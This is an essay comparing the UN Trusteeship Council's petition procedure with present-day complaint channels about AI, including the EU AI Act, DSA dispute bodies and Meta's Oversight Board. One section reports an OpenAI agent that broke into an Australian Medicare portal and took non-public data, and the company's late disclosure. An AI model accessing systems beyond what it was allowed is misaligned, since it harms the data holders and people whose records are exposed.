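The Council had more freedom after it adopted a resolution, because no rule required it to find out whether a government had complied. It could ask for special information about the action a government had taken or decide that it needed none, as the Standing Committee recommended in the case of the teacher J. J. Amoa. It did sometimes ask. The United Nations' *Index to Proceedings of the Trusteeship Council* (1954) lists a committee report on the action taken in response to the previous session's resolutions on petitions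 from French Cameroons and French Togoland. The committee held 55 meetings between September 1953 and March 1954, so it could probably have made such checks routine.

Twenty years later the Council still had no regular way of following up requests from inhabitants. In 1974 a member of the Congress of Micronesia, the legislature of the Pacific Islands, told the Council that the American High Commissioner could veto local laws. The legislator wanted the Council to make recommendations to the United States about the veto and the territory's budget. The High Commissioner answered that the Congress had passed only three bills over his veto in five years, and one of them had become law.

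According to the United Nations study of those years, the Soviet representative then asked how the United States responded to requests from the Congress of Micronesia. The American representative replied that the Council's resolutions went to the appropriate department in Washington, which considered them. Twenty-seven years after the Council first met, its President drew the American delegation's attention to a French suggestion that governments should in future tell the Council how they had followed up such requests.

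| Limit | Where it came from | Could the Council have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations did not bind governments | Charter | No |
| Administering authorities held half the seats | Charter | No |
| Governments had to agree to the dates of periodic visits | Charter | No |
| Governments had to agree to special investigations | Rule 97 | It could have changed the rule, but could not have forced a government to cooperate |
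| Nobody had to check whether a government had complied | The Council's rules | Yes |
| Replies relied mainly on the government's observations | The Council's practice | Partly, by asking petitioners and others for evidence |

### Types of outcome

In December 1947 a drafting committee proposed twelve resolutions on 33 petitions, and under all twelve the Council would take no action (UN Trusteeship Council, *Proposed Draft Resolutions on Certain Petitions Presented to the Trusteeship Council*, 1947).

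| Reason for taking no action | Draft resolutions | Petitions |
|---|---|---|
| The Council had already approved the government's policy | 2 | 14 |
| Another international body had dealt with the subject or was dealing with it | 3 | 10 |
| The proposal needed a different procedure | 5 | 7 |
| The complaint was too vague | 1 | 1 |
| The government had already granted the request | 1 | 1 |

This sample contains little about the grievances of colonized people. Most of the petitions came from Europeans or from organizations outside the territories, and three were proposals that the Council administer the polar regions. The Council was discussing the Ewe petitions separately at the same session.

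"No action" also covered quite different results. Eric Simenauer, a former resident of Tanganyika, no longer needed the Council's help because its government had decided to let him return. Mrs K. Maier had written four times about the British policy of sending German residents to Germany. Britain answered that her husband had belonged to the Nazi party since 1934. But it said she could draw on whatever remained of his assets after claims against them, and that the Tanganyika government would support her from public funds if necessary.

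Britain also promised to remind the Tanganyika government of its assurance that families would stay together. The Council had recorded this assurance in a resolution that April. Although the resolution approved the government's general policy, it gave later petitioners a written assurance to rely on.

Six petitions concerned a draft labour convention for colonial territories. In April the Council had forwarded two complaints that the convention's section on job discrimination did not mention sex. According to the Trusteeship Council report, the Council asked the International Labour Organization to report back on what its conference did about the question. The drafting committee could therefore note in December that the conference had acted. The Council could also have asked administering authorities to report back whenever it sent them a recommendation.

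#### Nine petitions in one afternoon

The nine petitions the Standing Committee considered at its meeting of 4 March 1954 are a better sample of inhabitants' complaints, although all came from French Cameroons. Most were about land or compensation. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Summary Record of the Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1954) covers the members' discussion of the draft replies.

| Main content of the draft reply | Petitions |
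|---|---|
| The French account, in some cases with a court or local procedure that the petitioner could use | 6 |
| A note that the petitioner had not answered the committee's telegram | 1 |
| A recommendation that France resume its investigation | 1 |
| Wording not recorded in the minutes | 1 |

The telegram had gone to Mboudou Ngono, who had received a payment after he petitioned. The committee wanted to know whether he maintained his complaint. He had not replied, so it proposed to record this and leave the case open. The Soviet representative, Sumskoi, pointed out that Ngono had asked for much more than he had received.

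Pierre Libii came closest to obtaining a remedy from the committee. He had sought payment from a forestry company for felled trees, and said that a Mr Guérin had insulted him. Syria proposed recommending that France resume its investigation and send the Council more information. Belgium objected that France had already investigated fully and shown that Libii was not entitled to compensation. The committee adopted Syria's proposal by four votes to none, with two abstentions. A proposal to tell Libii that he could sue Guérin for libel failed after two tied votes.

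The committee then approved the whole draft on Libii's petition by two votes to none, with four abstentions. It was the only one of the nine drafts known to include a request for government action. The Council still had to adopt it.

Later that year, the Council similarly asked France to reconsider Mensan Aihtson's expulsion from Togoland. In both cases, the Council asked the government to review its own decision without recommending what it should decide.

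#### Answers without a decision

The Council could also postpone a question. According to its minutes, it answered a petition on general conditions in Tanganyika by saying that a visiting mission had covered these questions and that the Council would not finish examining the mission's report until its fifth session. A speaker at a later meeting saw no need to study such petitions again, because the Council had "already replied to all these petitioners".

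Petitions on general problems usually received no separate answer. At its session in the summer of 1960, the Council took 1,971 petitions and 74 communications of this kind into account when it reviewed conditions in the territories. According to the United Nations study of the early years, from 1954 UN officials were supposed to list the problems raised in such petitions and attach the list to the working paper on each territory. A complaint about schools could therefore influence a recommendation on education, but the petitioner would have found that influence very hard to trace.

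### The Western Samoan petition

The Western Samoan petition of 18 November 1946 led to much more. Its signatories included the *Fautua* (high-ranking Samoan advisers to the administration), members of the Legislative Council, associate judges and district representatives. They asked for self-government. Many already held public office, which made it difficult to dismiss them as a minority with no following.

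The Council acted quickly on New Zealand's proposal for a mission. On 22 April 1947 it asked France, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States to plan the visit, and invited New Zealand to join them. *Resolutions Adopted by the Trusteeship Council During Its First Session* (1947) provides for a visit between June and August, "if agreeable to the New Zealand Government".

Two days later the Council authorized the mission, which was to investigate the petition and stay long enough "to ascertain all the relevant facts". The Council's report on the session records the approval of this resolution but not the vote count. The members were Francis Sayre, the Council's President; Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium; and Eduardo Cruz-Coke of Chile, who replaced Awni Khalidy of Iraq when Khalidy could not travel.

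The Samoans obtained self-government in stages. New Zealand gave the territory a new legislature in 1948 and further powers in later years, and Western Samoa became independent on 1 January 1962. The petition was only one cause of these changes, since New Zealand had been willing to have its policy examined from the start. But the petitioners obtained an inquiry in Western Samoa within months of the Council's first meeting. When petitioners in French Cameroons asked for a special mission in 1955, the Council sent only its regular one.

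### The Marshall Islanders' petitions

On 1 March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands, part of the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands. In April, Marshallese leaders and residents petitioned the UN for an immediate end to the tests. If the United States judged further tests absolutely necessary, the petitioners wanted the Americans to move people and their possessions to a safe distance first, teach the islanders how to protect themselves, and set aside money for those who had to leave.

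Dwight Heine, a superintendent of schools and one of the petition's main authors, went to New York as a member of the American delegation. The American representative said that the United States could not provide his transport any other way and that Heine was free to give his own opinions. The Standing Committee questioned him as a petitioner. The arrangement got Heine to New York, but it made him dependent on the government he was complaining about.

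The committee considered three draft resolutions and adopted none, and the drafts then went to the full Council. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Dependent Area Affairs*, the American official Gerig set out the votes for a colleague who worked on atomic energy.

| Draft | Standing Committee | Full Council |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1 for, 3 against, 2 abstaining | 1 for, 9 against, 2 abstaining |
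| India, main paragraphs | 2 for, 3 against, 1 abstaining (whole draft) | 2 for, 7 against, 3 abstaining |
| India, shortened version | Not put to a vote | 3 for, 7 against, 2 abstaining |
| Belgium, France and United Kingdom | 3 for, 3 against | 9 for, 3 against |

India wanted the International Court of Justice to advise on whether the tests were lawful. An opinion from the Court would have given the islanders an answer from a body in which the United States had no vote, though it would not have stopped the tests. The Council rejected the Indian draft and adopted resolution 1082 (XIV), recommending that the United States take precautions, including those the petitioners had requested, if it considered more tests necessary for world peace and security.

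The petitioners had therefore obtained support for their second choice, precautions. They had asked for these as well as an end to the tests, which gave friendly governments a part of the petition they could endorse. The United States also voted for the resolution, giving up little because it remained free to decide whether to continue the tests.

The Marshall Islanders petitioned again in 1956, and the Council again did not call for an end to the nuclear tests. The United States continued testing in the territory until 1958.

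Western Samoa and the Marshall Islands had the same formal rights before the Council, apart from the Pacific Islands' special status as a strategic area. Their results differed mainly because the Samoans wanted something New Zealand was prepared to discuss, whereas the Marshallese wanted the United States to give up a military programme. New Zealand accepted an inquiry without the Council having to persuade it, but the Council did not seriously try to persuade the United States to stop testing.

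### Petitions that lapsed at independence

The Council could close a case before answering it if the trusteeship ended. When French Cameroons became independent, the Council dropped 95 specific petitions and closed 1,948 general petitions and 15 communications about the territory.

The agenda of the Council's first session of 1960 contained 393 specific petitions, and the Council adopted resolutions on only three. It left 295 unexamined for lack of special representatives, including 127 concerning Somaliland and 124 concerning British Cameroons.

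The timing of independence made a large difference to whether the Council answered petitions. Trusteeship in Somaliland was due to end on 1 July 1960, which left the Council one session to deal with the territory's petitions. It closed only two of them because of independence, and the total number of petitions it resolved at that session suggests that it answered most of the others.

The Council could defend these closures in law, because Article 87 no longer applied once a territory stopped being a trust territory. Requests for a new school or a change in the election law were now matters for the new government. The defence is less convincing for a claim that French forces had destroyed someone's house. France was still a member of both the UN and the Council, and independence did not change what its forces had done. The Council had no power to award compensation, but it could at least have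 asked France to report on the outstanding claims.

Shortly before trusteeship ended in Ruanda-Urundi in 1962, the Council referred all of the territory's petitions to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee. At the same session, it decided not to consider petitions from Tanganyika and British Cameroons because trusteeship there had already ended.

After the Council abolished the Standing Committee in 1962, it dealt with the few remaining petitions itself. Three came from Hammer DeRoburt, the head chief of Nauru, who mainly wanted talks over the island's phosphate deposits to resume. The talks had taken place by the time the Council considered his petitions in 1967, and he proposed withdrawing them. The United Nations study that reports the case does not establish whether the petitions helped to restart the talks. Nauru became independent in January 1968.

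Only seven petitions from New Guinea came before the Council between 1967 and 1969. These petitions and a few communications raised subjects such as unequal pay for men and women, and land for former soldiers. One writer suggested that the next visiting mission include a woman, so that the territory's women leaders could speak freely and separately from the men. The Council took note of them all and drew the petitioners' attention to the government's observations and the Council's own discussions.

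### Why the remedies were weak

The equal division of seats could explain the Standing Committee's tie over the Marshall Islands, but not the vote in the full Council. There the same draft passed by nine votes to three because half of the non-administering members (China, El Salvador and Haiti) joined the six administering authorities in supporting a recommendation that allowed the tests to continue. If the Council had split along the usual line, it would have tied and adopted nothing.

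The General Assembly's experience also suggests that the voting rules were only part of the problem. Governing states were a small minority in its Fourth Committee, which supported returning the Meru people's land, yet the Meru did not get it back. With different voting rules, the Council might well have adopted stronger recommendations, but governments could still have ignored them.

Many of the Council's replies to individuals were cautious because it depended on the accused government for facts. In March 1954 the Standing Committee considered a land claim by the Ipouabato family of Kribi, in French Cameroons, who said that the former German administration had agreed to pay rent. Sumskoi objected that the committee had only France's "bare statement" that no such agreement existed, and argued that in Africa a spoken promise counted for more than a written document.

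Scheyven of Belgium asked whether the German records had survived. The French representative said officials had examined them, including the land register, and found no trace of rent. At the United Kingdom's suggestion, the committee changed its draft to say only that the official records showed no payments to the family. This was an improvement because the committee no longer treated missing paperwork as proof that nobody had made a promise. But it still had to accept France's description of records that its members had not seen.

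The committee also told the family that they could go to court. Its chairman had suggested asking France to provide them with legal assistance, but France called this pointless after so many years, and the committee left it out. Legal help would have cost France little and made the advice more useful, so this was a limit the committee imposed on itself.

The growing number of petitions explains much of the later delay, but not the weakness of the early replies. The Council had few petitions before it in 1947, but its drafting committee proposed taking no action on any of the 33 petitions in the sample. On 4 March 1954 the Standing Committee spent about a quarter of an hour on each draft reply, after studying the petitions at earlier meetings. Its members had time to argue over single sentences, and they deleted a passage praising the economic benefits of a plantation from one reply, but they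 obtained no new evidence.

Cold War alignments made it harder to form a majority for anything stronger. The Soviet draft on nuclear tests received only the Soviet vote, although India and Syria also opposed the draft that the Council adopted. India and Syria apparently wanted to criticize the tests without joining the Soviet Union. The Americans also saw the debate partly in Cold War terms. According to a note to Gerig's memorandum, an American official praised Heine as an effective spokesman for the islanders, the United States and the "free world". Alignment explains the routine land cases much less well, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much at stake in them.

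Defenders of the procedure can answer that publicity was itself a result. A government had to explain its conduct to other states, and it could avoid embarrassment by settling a complaint before the Council discussed it. Ngono's payment, Simenauer's permission to return to Tanganyika and the talks on Nauru all came before the Council had decided anything, so a count of resolutions would miss them. The Marshallese petition also led officials in Washington to study the legality of the tests, because India planned to raise the question in the General Assembly.

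This defence is plausible, although there is no direct evidence in any of these cases that the petition caused the government to act. Publicity also worked only if other governments paid attention. In the 1970s the legislature of the Mariana Islands, a district of the Pacific Islands territory, told the UN that it would secede "by force of arms if necessary". The Council took note of this message in a batch with others.

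## Complaint channels for people affected by those who control AI

An AI steward is a company, trust or public body that controls advanced AI and says it does so for the benefit of others. The states that governed trust territories made a similar claim. Like the inhabitants of those territories, people affected by an AI steward did not choose it, and if its system harms them, they may have to complain to a body that supervises the steward.

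*The Opportunity in the Storm* (Damodaran, 2025) treats AI as part of the "global commons" and proposes reviving the Trusteeship Council, which suspended operations in 1994, as its trustee. The idea builds on a 2021 suggestion by António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, that states could use the Council to act on behalf of future generations. Damodaran, a former UN official, wants academic networks to supply the evidence so that the Council need not spend time listening to individual experts or organizations. The proposal does not mention petitions, so using the petition record to judge today's complaint channels goes beyond Damodaran's argument.

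### Six questions from the petition record

The strengths and weaknesses of the petition procedure suggest six questions to ask about any complaint channel:

1. Who may complain, and about what? Almost anyone could petition the Council, even for political change, but only about trust territories.
2. Can a complaint bypass the party it concerns? Petitioners could write directly to New York, although the governing state then received a copy with their names.
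3. Who supplies the facts? The governing state usually did, and when France and Britain refused to comment on petitions from banned parties, the Council left them unexamined.
4. Who decides? Governing states held half the seats on the Council.
5. What can the deciding body order? The Council could only make recommendations.
6. Who checks compliance? No rule required anyone to do so.

### The EU's AI Act

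Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act is almost as open as the Council's rules were. Any person or organization with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Complainants need not be customers of the company or show personal harm. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures. The article does not entitle complainants to a decision, a deadline or compensation.

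Article 86 is narrower but gives individuals a definite right. It applies when an organization uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a rejected job applicant could ask an employer how screening software had affected the outcome, but would still depend on the employer for the facts.

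Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, did not change that date but postponed the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set requirements for them. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

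The postponement still weakens both rights. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. An employer could therefore argue that it owes the job applicant no explanation until December 2027. Until then, a complaint under Article 85 about a high-risk system will often have no rule to rely on. Complainants can already rely on other parts of the Act. Since 2 December 2026, for example, it has banned certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

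Some complainants may also have trouble finding the right authority. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in the summer of 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed authorities. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had given the European Commission a final contact point, and three others had given provisional ones.

Complaints about the largest AI companies will mostly be a matter for the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Omnibus made it solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can respond to an Article 85 complaint with powers that had no equivalent at the Trusteeship Council. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and demand access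 to its AI systems. The office can also order a company to comply with the Act, fine it and impose daily penalties until it obeys. The company must then describe what it has done.

The complainant has a much weaker position than the company. Before the AI Office finds an infringement, it must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company can seek access to the file, but the new provisions give the complainant neither right. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office must say within four months whether it will, but it has no such deadline for answering an individual complainant. Any fines go into the EU budget. A successful complaint could therefore end a harmful practice without the complainant receiving any money or a reply.

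Complainants may also find it harder to gather facts. Companies can decide that some systems used in high-risk areas are not themselves high-risk, and the Omnibus reduced what they must publish about those systems. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights group EDRi, argues that the change will leave affected people less able to fight back.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms' decisions to remove content, leave it up or suspend an account. Platforms rely heavily on AI to make these decisions. Article 20 requires platforms to have an internal complaint system, and Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator.

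An Article 20 complaint goes to the company that made the decision. The petition record would suggest that this is a serious weakness, but companies have reversed many decisions. According to Commission figures reported by Agence Europe, users contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and 30 per cent of these, about 50 million, were overturned. Nearly all of these challenges must have gone through the platforms' own systems, since the independent bodies have handled only tens of thousands of cases. The figures support what Poynton, the British representative, argued in 1947, that local officials could settle many small complaints quickly without involving the UN.

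Regulators still need to watch internal complaint systems. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur (2026) reports that poor internal complaint handling was one of the main subjects of its investigations in 2025.

#### Independent dispute bodies

Nine bodies in eight EU countries settle disputes under Article 21, usually free for the user. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its chief executive, Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. Another, User Rights, received 8,749 cases in the period covered by its 2025 report and declared 4,281 inadmissible, about half of them because they fell outside Article 21.

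These bodies depend on platforms to send them the disputed content, and platforms often do not. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe nothing in its first ten months, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. By the end of March 2026, the centre had also received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions on other platforms, but had been able to review the relevant content in fewer than 150.

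The bodies have partly solved this problem by often deciding for the user when a platform doesn't provide the information they need. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights made 66 per cent of its decisions on restricted content without this information, and decided for the user in nearly all of these cases. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 7,000 similar default decisions. By contrast, a government's silence could stop the Trusteeship Council from examining a petition at all.

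But a default decision puts little pressure on a platform, because decisions under Article 21 are not binding. Platforms only have to engage with the dispute body in good faith. User Rights found that TikTok handled content in line with its rulings in almost 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 13 per cent for Meta's platforms. Users got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7 per cent against Meta.

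Staff of User Rights co-wrote the article, and dispute bodies have an interest in gaining stronger powers. But that interest does not easily explain the gap between two companies that the same body measured in the same way. The gap suggests that the results depend largely on how willing each company is to cooperate.

#### ChatGPT and the Act

ChatGPT users will probably not gain access to these dispute settlement bodies soon. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act covers decisions by online platforms (Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*), but on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a very large online search engine. From January 2027, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will have to assess risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means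 for OpenAI and the EU*). A user who thinks OpenAI has broken the Act can still complain to a regulator under Article 53.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about content on its platforms. People must first appeal to Meta, and the board then selects which cases to hear. The board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* states that Meta must implement rulings in individual cases. The board also recommends policy changes, which Meta can reject.

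A recent Meta Oversight Board case concerned a fake, AI-generated video of a Scottish councillor making an inflammatory remark about refugees, which a Facebook user posted in November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026) recounts that the councillor and another person reported the video, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Both appealed. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the board overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up, ruled on a second video, and made nine recommendations.

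The councillor got a binding order, which petitioners to the Trusteeship Council could not. The Oversight Board also kept her name out of its decision, whereas petitioners could not hide theirs from the governing state. But the ruling came about ten months after the video appeared. According to the board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the video was to be removed because it contained hate speech against refugees. That reason would not help someone whose fake video insulted nobody else.

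Meta reports how far it has followed the board's recommendations. By December 2025 it had responded to 326 of them, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). An appendix published by Meta lists 89 recommendations: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and 2 on which it plans no further updates. The board keeps its own tracker, so outsiders can compare the two accounts. The Trusteeship Council never created a regular record of this kind.

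| Question | Trusteeship Council | AI Act, Article 85 | Digital Services Act, Article 21 | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | Anyone, about a trust territory | Anyone, about an infringement of the Act | Platform users in the EU, about moderation decisions | People who have appealed to Meta about content |
| Can they bypass the other party? | Yes, but it received a copy | Yes | Yes, but it receives the user's explanation | Only after an appeal to Meta |
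| Who supplies the facts? | Mainly the governing state | The company, the complainant and inspectors | The user and the platform | Mainly Meta and the people who appeal |
| Who decides? | States, half of them governing trust territories | A national authority or the AI Office | A certified independent body | A board that Meta set up |
| What can it order? | Nothing | Compliance and fines | Nothing | Removal or restoration of content |
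| Who checks compliance? | Nobody was required to | The authority | Platforms report, and some dispute bodies ask | Meta reports, and the board tracks |

### The Medicare breach of June 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

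| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
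| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, because 83 of the 97 days passed before it told anyone in the Australian government. Its staff had recorded the incident four weeks earlier.

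Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, and that the breach might have affected three other government systems.

#### Where could an affected person complain?

The channels above would have been little use to an Australian worried about their medical data. The Oversight Board deals only with Meta, and Article 21 only with moderation decisions by platforms. Anyone can complain under Article 85, but the AI Act probably did not apply to an internal agent that OpenAI had not put on the EU market and that had attacked an Australian server.

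The Australian National Audit Office notes that Australia's Information Commissioner receives privacy complaints about government agencies. The Commissioner could receive a complaint about how Services Australia had protected its portal, but that complaint would be against the victim of the break-in. Action against OpenAI would raise newer legal questions. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how Australian criminal and privacy law might apply when an AI system accesses data without permission.

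An individual would also struggle to show that the breach had affected them. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). If that is right, the breach may not have harmed any individual patient, and the Australian government was the main injured party.

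The agency could examine its own server, so it did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account. Patients had no such access and learned more only after Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and a minister released almost 100 pages of them in November. Parliament therefore served a similar role to the UN's Fourth Committee, as a political forum where people could demand facts that a complaint procedure had not produced.

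The six questions do not cover whether people know what has happened to them. Most petitioners in the trust territories did know, because they had lost a job or seen police in their village. Someone whose data an AI agent has copied may never find out. A right to complain would do little for that person unless the company or the government also had a duty to inform them. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities. That would let regulators investigate sooner, but the people affected might still not be told.

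### Where the analogy fails

A trust territory had borders, one governing state and one Council to supervise it. An AI service can affect people in many countries at once. For example, an American company's agent broke into an Australian portal. No single body supervises such a service everywhere. People can sometimes avoid an AI company by not using its products, while the subjects of a colonial government could not avoid its rule. But Medicare patients' data was at risk whether or not they used ChatGPT.

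Most AI stewards are companies, and governments have more power over companies than the Trusteeship Council had over France or Britain. The AI Office can call on the police if a company obstructs an inspection, whereas the Council needed a state's consent for a special investigation. The weak remedies of the petition procedure are therefore a poor guide to what regulators can achieve today. They are a better guide to cases where a government controls the AI or protects a company based in its country from foreign regulators.

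Petitioners often had only the courts of the government they were complaining about. People harmed by an AI company can often sue it in a court independent of the company, though the cost may deter them, as it did many inhabitants of trust territories.

Trusteeship was also supposed to end in self-government or independence. Petitioners could therefore ask when it would end and who would govern afterwards, and the UN had to treat both questions as legitimate. AI companies have no comparable obligation to hand over control to the people their systems affect. The complaint channels described here deal with broken rules or individual decisions about content. None of them could consider a demand that someone else control a powerful AI system, so a group making that demand would have to take its case to a legislature, even if it followed every procedure. The closest historical parallel is the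 Ewe petition for a different administering authority.

### Automated complaints in large numbers

AI makes it easy to produce complaints and reasons for them. One person could use a language model to write thousands of letters that differ in style and detail. UN officials could recognize mass campaigns partly because the petitions resembled one another, a clue that a supervisory body today might not have. The secret British plan to arrange a large number of petitions for integrating Togoland needed many people to write or sign them, but an automated campaign would need very few.

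A body that receives such complaints should not treat the number of complaints as a vote. It could group them by subject and answer each argument once, as the Council did with many general petitions. It would also have to search the groups for individual grievances, as two states did with the communications from the Cameroons. Software could now do a first search very cheaply, but the company that the complaints are about should not run it. In the councillor's case, Meta's own systems classified her report as not a priority.

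Requiring complainants to prove who they are would stop many fake complaints, but could expose real people to retaliation. An independent body could reduce this risk by checking names itself and sharing them only when the company needed them to investigate.

Organized complaints can also be useful evidence. Hughes reports that three civil society organizations submitted more than 1,000 disputes to Appeals Centre Europe about harmful posts that platforms had left up. When the Centre reviewed the posts, it disagreed with the platforms 68 per cent of the time. Rejecting these disputes because they came in bulk would have been a mistake.

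AI can also help complainants. Eder and colleagues used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to translate dispute bodies' reports from other languages. The Council did not guarantee to translate petitions, but a modern complaint body would have little excuse for not guaranteeing it.

### Courts and regulators compared with petitions

The limits on what the Council could do for petitioners are a strong argument for relying on courts and regulators instead. A court can compel a company to produce evidence and can award compensation. A regulator can investigate at no charge to the complainant, and can address a practice that harms thousands of people too slightly for any of them to sue. Where either is available, a petition to a body that can only make recommendations would be a poor substitute.

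A court needs a recognized legal claim, and a regulator chooses which complaints to pursue. Petitioners to the Trusteeship Council did not need a legal claim, and the Secretary-General circulated many of their petitions to other governments without waiting for the accused state to reply. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office must publish its main enforcement decisions but not the complaints it receives, so other regulators and the public may never learn of a complaint if the Office takes no action on it. A public register could list each complaint without personal details, along with the company's reply and any action the regulator took. The regulator would have to remove confidential or defamatory material first, but the register would preserve the most useful feature of the petition procedure with little extra work.
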